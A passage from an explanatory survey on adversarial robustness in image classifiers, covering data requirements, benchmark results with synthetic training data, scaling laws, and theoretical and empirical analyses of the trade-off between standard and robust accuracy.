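| 16 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

As the number of examples grows, m settles near 1. At ε = 0.8, m eventually exceeds ε almost every time, and both classifiers have w = 1. At ε = 1.2, m almost always stays below ε, so the robust classifier has w = 0 and doesn't use the input, while the ordinary classifier keeps improving. Chen and colleagues state a limit for the gap that is twice as large in this case, which would require a robust weight of −1 instead of 0, but the gap rises and falls in the same way.

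This is consistent with the earlier results, because the gap is measured on unaltered inputs, and more data can make a classifier more robust while the gap grows. In the case where the gap never closes, the attacker can move each class's mean past the other's, so no classifier could be robust. The initial rise at smaller ε is more surprising, and it lasts longer when the data are noisy or when ε is close to the class mean. Chen and colleagues found similar patterns in simulated linear regression but did not test deep networks.

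### The record on image benchmarks

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen a great deal since 2018, and most of the leading results used extra data. RobustBench, the catalogue from which Bunzel took the figures quoted earlier, tests models with AutoAttack. The table shows selected results at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Its last row comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues.

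| Year | Extra training data | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | none (Mądry and colleagues' method) | 44.04% |
| 2019 | unlabelled photographs | 59.53% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 73.71% |
| 2025 | 50 million synthetic images | 74.97% |

Bunzel lists 75.28% for the most robust model, but RobustBench has since lowered that figure to 73.10%, after an attack adapted to the model's defence found more errors.

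Wu and colleagues also report robust accuracy of 86.06% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and 44.07% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The top CIFAR-100 entry in RobustBench is 42.67%. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories, the usual ℓ∞ radius is 4/255, and the highest figure in Bunzel's survey is 62.12%. All of these figures are upper limits found with AutoAttack.

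The networks in the table also became larger and trained for longer, so extra data do not explain the whole rise. Comparisons within a single project isolate the effect of data better. Two networks from 2020 in RobustBench share the same design, and the one with extra data reached 65.87%, compared with 57.14% for the other. Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images while keeping the network and training length fixed. Under 40-step PGD, accuracy was 56.85% with real photographs only, 73.77% with 90% synthetic images and 73.56% with synthetic images only. They did not stop training early, so robust overfitting may partly explain the low accuracy with real photographs only.

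The synthetic images come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) notes that the standard recipe trains the diffusion model without additional real data. The millions of synthetic CIFAR-10 images therefore derive from the same 50,000 photographs already used to train the classifier.

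The lower bound in the Gaussian model covers every algorithm, including one that trains an image generator on its examples and then trains a classifier on the generator's output. If CIFAR-10 had been too small in the sense of the theorem, synthetic images could not have raised robust accuracy by so much. The training methods of 2018 left useful information in the photographs unused. Schmidt and colleagues had suggested that the dataset might be too small, but the later results make that a less likely explanation of the 47%.

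Synthetic data also help on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues started from networks pretrained on other images. Adding 4 million synthetic images during adversarial training raised one network's robust accuracy from 49.40% to 54.34%, and also training it to imitate the diffusion model's internal features raised this to 56.42%.

Large amounts of ordinary training data improve robustness much less. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. With ten times as much data, attacks succeeded about 3.2 percentage points less often. This may overstate the effect of data, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger. The attacks were visible changes, such as geometric patterns laid over the picture, so the result does not directly apply to perturbation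 balls.

### How far more data can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 depends on the amount of data. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality and fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. For a given amount of computation, the best choice is to increase N and D at about the same rate, provided the images are of high quality. Earlier work had used networks that were too large and too little data. With the same computation as the 2023 network in the table, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69%. Their largest run produced the 73.71% in the table.

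The constant E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and a network of unlimited size. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with synthetic images as good as real ones. They also estimate that reaching this accuracy with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

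To find out why the limit is below 100%, three members of the team classified the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best network. Average human accuracy was 90.46%, close to the predicted limit, assuming that people would get the other 7,371 images right. They judged that 727 of the altered images no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some clearly showed a different one. Leaving out those 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The study is small, and the volunteers knew its purpose, but it suggests that a radius of 8/255 is large enough to change what some of these small pictures show. The Gaussian example has no such limit because its clouds are far apart compared with ε, so with enough data the robust error falls to Φ(−15), which is practically zero.

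## Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured the loss on CIFAR-10 with one network design and several ℓ∞ radii:

| Training radius | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at that radius | Same, after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
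| 0 (ordinary training) | 92.20% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

The loss of accuracy was smaller on MNIST, where standard accuracy fell from 99.31% to 97.37% at ε = 0.3 and rose very slightly at ε = 0.1. Tsipras and colleagues argued that some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable even with unlimited data, and proved that it is unavoidable for an artificial data distribution.

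### One reliable input and many weak ones

In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input number, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d other input numbers is Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak input has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label with probability Φ(3), or 99.87%. The average therefore predicts the label better than x₁, which is right 95% of the time.

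An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak input. Each weak input then has mean −0.03y, as it would for the opposite label, and their average has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. The attacker cannot flip the sign of x₁, because that would require changing it by more than 1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that this limits every classifier. If the standard error rate is q, the robust accuracy at ε = 2η or more is at most

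p/(1 − p) · q

For p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19 times the standard error rate. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy, the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it.

The proof compares unaltered and attacked examples in which x₁ and the weak inputs point to different labels. Such conflicts make up 5% of the unaltered data, and in these the weak inputs are right. The attack reverses the weak inputs, so conflicts make up 95% of the attacked data, and in these x₁ is right. No classifier can tell the two kinds of conflict apart, because the numbers it receives have the same distribution in both. To keep its standard error at 1%, a classifier can follow x₁ in at most a fifth of conflicts, since a fifth of 5% is 1%. Under attack it is then right on at most a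 fifth of the 95%, which is 19%. Contradicting x₁ and the weak inputs when they agree could raise accuracy under attack a little, but it would lower standard accuracy far more.

This argument makes no assumption about the classifier's form or training, so it covers deep networks trained on unlimited data. But it does depend on the data and the radius. If x₁ were always right, a classifier could use it alone and be perfectly accurate and robust. At ε = 0.015, the average of the weak inputs would still give the right label 93.3% of the time.

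In a linear classifier, each unit of weight on a weak input adds η to the average margin but lets the attacker subtract ε. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, a support vector machine trained in the ordinary way has more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak inputs zero weight, so both accuracies equal p.

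### The same pattern in handwritten digits

Tsipras and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST, with ε = 0.2. By the reasoning above, a pixel should help a robust classifier only if its average product with the label exceeds ε in absolute value. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels with almost no relation to the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose relation to the label fell below a threshold. On the training digits, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 98.38% to 94.05% and reached a robust accuracy of 76.05%. The ordinary classifier's robust accuracy on new digits was 14.95%.

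The published results for the robust classifier on new digits must contain an error. They give 70.05% accuracy on unaltered digits and 74.65% under attack. An attacker can always leave a digit unchanged, so accuracy under attack cannot be higher than accuracy on unaltered digits.

Ordinary training on only the pixels most strongly related to the label also produced a robust classifier, and with few enough pixels it was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding less strongly related pixels raised standard accuracy and lowered robustness, as the model predicts.

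Much of this trade-off comes from the linear classifier, however. At the same radius, an adversarially trained network reached 98.99% standard accuracy and 92.86% accuracy under PGD on the harder task of classifying all ten digits. With ordinary training, the same network reached 99.31% standard accuracy, so adversarial training lowered it by about a third of a percentage point.

### How the cost varies in linear models

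For some linear models, theorists have calculated the cost exactly. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, assume independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1 and true values w₀·x plus noise of variance σ². A model with weights w then has a mean squared error of

S = σ² + ‖w − w₀‖₂²

An ℓ2 attacker raises this to

S + 2√(2/π) · ε‖w‖₂√S + ε²‖w‖₂²

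The best possible compromises between the two errors all have weights c·w₀, with c between 0 and 1. The following values are for σ = 1, ‖w₀‖₂ = 1 and ε = 0.5:

| c | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Even someone who knew a linear model's true weights would have to give up some accuracy on ordinary inputs to gain accuracy on attacked ones, because a longer weight vector lets the attacker shift the prediction further. Javanmard and colleagues prove that adversarial training reaches the best possible tradeoffs between the two as the number of examples per weight grows without limit.

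With less data, adversarial training can lower both standard and adversarial error. When there are fewer examples than weights, ordinary training fits the noise, and a small or moderate training radius reduces the standard error by shrinking the weights. With ten examples per weight, as the radius grows, the standard error hardly changes at first and then rises quickly. Tsipras and colleagues similarly found that adversarial training improved networks' standard accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when they used the full datasets.

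In classification, the cost also depends on the attacker's norm. Suppose one input has mean 2y, 400 others have mean 0.1y, and all have independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The formula for two Gaussian clouds gives these accuracies:

| Weights | No attack | ℓ∞, ε = 0.1 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the means | 99.8% | 91.0% | 99.0% |
| Strong input only | 97.7% | 97.1% | 93.3% |

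Defending against the ℓ2 attacker doesn't reduce standard accuracy, because weights proportional to the means are best with or without an attack. The ℓ∞ attacker can change all 400 weak inputs at once, so dropping them raises robust accuracy by 6.1 percentage points, but it also lowers standard accuracy by 2.1 points.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, showed that the outcome of training with limited data of this kind depends on whether some linear classifier is correct on the whole ball of allowed perturbations around every training example. Such a classifier almost certainly exists when the number of training examples per input dimension is below a threshold, and almost certainly does not exist above it. The threshold falls as the radius of the balls grows.

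- Below the threshold, ℓ2 training has no effect on standard accuracy, because the direction with the largest margin stays the same. Training against ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attacks lowers standard accuracy.
- Above the threshold, ℓ2 training raises standard accuracy. ℓ∞ training raises it at first, then lowers it as the radius increases further.

As the ℓ∞ radius increases from zero, standard accuracy can therefore fall, rise and fall again. Simulations with 400 inputs matched these predictions closely.

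The mix of features also matters. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) studies labels that depend on whether a weighted sum of the inputs, plus some noise, is positive. If all inputs have the same variance and the attacker can change them equally, the effect of ℓ2 adversarial training disappears as the amount of data grows. The spread of the classifier's score, which is the sum of the inputs weighted by w, and the amount the attacker can change that score are then both proportional to ‖w‖₂, so no direction of the weights is safer than another. This is compatible with the regression result because shrinking the weights changes a predicted number but not a predicted label.

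Accuracy and robustness trade off when some input features vary more than others. Suppose the label is the sign of x₁ + x₂, where x₁ has standard deviation 3 and x₂ has standard deviation 1, and an attacker can move each input by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε = 1. A linear classifier with equal weights makes no errors on unperturbed inputs but has a robust error of 34.5%. Using only x₁ raises the error on unperturbed inputs to 10.2% and lowers the robust error to 28.1%. Equal weights are better against a weak attacker, because at ε = 0.1 their robust error is only 3.6%, which is below the 10.2% error that x₁ alone gives without any attack.

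Tanner and colleagues prove that, with plentiful data, giving fragile features more protection during training raises the standard error but reduces the share of correctly classified examples that an attacker can flip, so total robust error may go up or down. They also find that training can neutralise attacks without losing accuracy when those attacks mainly change inputs irrelevant to the label, because a classifier can ignore such inputs.

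### Fragile features in real images

The trade-off model requires features that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* calls a feature useful if it correlates positively with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation of each input. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, x₁ is robustly useful, and the weak inputs are useful but not robustly useful.

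To find out whether real photographs contain such features, the researchers built a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they slightly altered a photograph of a dog until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. A person would still see a dog, but the researchers labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

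| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, each class given another class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into a few broad classes such as dogs and birds. On CIFAR-10, guessing would give 10%.

The bottom row is the strongest evidence. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will misclassify real dogs as cats. The network must therefore get its 43.7% accuracy from patterns that occur both in the tiny perturbations and in real photographs of the new class.

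Gabriel Goh objected that the perturbations might also shift robust features slightly towards the new label. Goh found that this shift could explain a small part of the accuracy with random labels. It cannot explain the results in the bottom row, where the robust features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful. Fragile features therefore explain some adversarial examples but not all, as the original paper acknowledges.

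In another experiment, the researchers tried to remove the fragile features. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and altered it until it produced nearly the same values as the training image in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these altered images gave a network with good accuracy both with and without an attack. When they used an ordinary network to generate the images instead, the network trained on them had almost no robustness. Ang Li and others challenged these findings in 2023, reporting that networks trained on the supposedly robust images had little robustness under AutoAttack, and that the fragile features were of little use to methods that learn without labels.

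The relabelling experiment shows that ordinary networks can learn from fragile features, but not that high accuracy requires them, since robust features might be enough. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* itself describes data for which ordinary training finds a fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists.

### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that such a classifier exists for the standard image datasets. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class:

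| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to the training set | Smallest distance within the training set | Twice the usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.010 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the figures leave out a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images.

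If images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class of the nearest possible image is perfectly accurate and robust. A perturbed image is at most ε from its original, so it is more than ε from every image of any other class. All the distances in the table exceed 2ε.

But applying the rule requires knowing every possible image of each class, and the table covers only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on new images unless the datasets represent all possible images well.

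The argument depends heavily on that assumption, because the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak inputs each, the closest two examples with different labels are typically more than 4 apart, while 2ε is 0.12. The separation is large because the ℓ∞ distance is the largest of 10,000 differences, and two noisy examples almost always differ a lot in at least one input. Yet no classifier for these data can combine 99% standard accuracy with more than 19% robust accuracy. A large separation in a finite sample is therefore weak evidence that a robust classifier exists.

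People recognise most objects despite small changes to a picture, which also suggests that robustness need not cost accuracy. But in a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, some CIFAR-10 photographs no longer clearly showed the labelled object after changes of 8/255. Perfect robust accuracy at that radius may therefore be impossible, even though the original photographs are far apart.

### When a robust classifier exists but is out of reach

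Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, there may be too little data to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) proves this with data in which every coordinate of an input except the last is +1 or −1 at random. A fixed rule, chosen at random, assigns a label to each combination of these signs. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number.

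A classifier that reads only the last input is easy to learn and always right on unaltered data. The attacker can set that input to zero, so a robust classifier has to know the rule for the signs. The 22 sign inputs have about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. The learner can only guess on the rest, so its average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%. The classes satisfy the separation condition exactly, because examples with different labels differ in at least one sign, which puts them at least 2 apart. A classifier that knew the whole rule would be perfectly accurate and robust for any ε below 1.

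Real data are much less extreme, but Prach and Lampert found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10. An ordinary classifier can predict the labels well using only directions that contain a tiny part of the variation between images, too little for a robust classifier to use. Networks built to be robust could fit the training images robustly, so their main difficulty was with new images. More training data reliably improved them.

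Yang and colleagues also found large gaps between training and test accuracy in robust networks. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, to two robust training methods narrowed these gaps and improved both standard and robust accuracy. Both accuracies could not have improved if the networks had already reached an unavoidable limit.

A model that is too simple can also create a trade-off. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are +1 or −1 at random, the label is their product, and x₃ is 0.01 times the label. A linear classifier can be perfectly accurate by using x₃, but an attacker with ε = 0.02 can flip the sign of x₃. Without a reliable x₃, a linear classifier can correctly label at most three of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂. A network with two ReLU units can compute |x₁ + x₂| − 1, which has the right sign for every combination and every ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 0.5. Requiring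 robustness to this attack therefore lowers the best possible accuracy of a linear model from 100% to 75%, while the network remains perfectly accurate.

### The gap in recent models

On CIFAR-10, standard and robust accuracy have risen together since 2017. Mądry and colleagues' network had 87.3% standard accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy, while the most robust model in Bunzel's survey has 93.6% and 73.10%. Much of the loss in accuracy that robust networks showed in 2017 and 2018 was therefore avoidable, and methods that used more data and larger networks have reversed it.

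How much standard accuracy robust models still lose depends on the comparison. The ordinary network in the relabelling experiment reached 95.3%, less than two points above the robust model, but the robust model benefited from newer methods. A vision transformer that Google pretrained on about 300 million other photographs reached 99.5% in 2020, almost six points above the robust model, but it had far more real data. Neither comparison keeps both the network and the data the same, so neither isolates the effect of robustness on accuracy.
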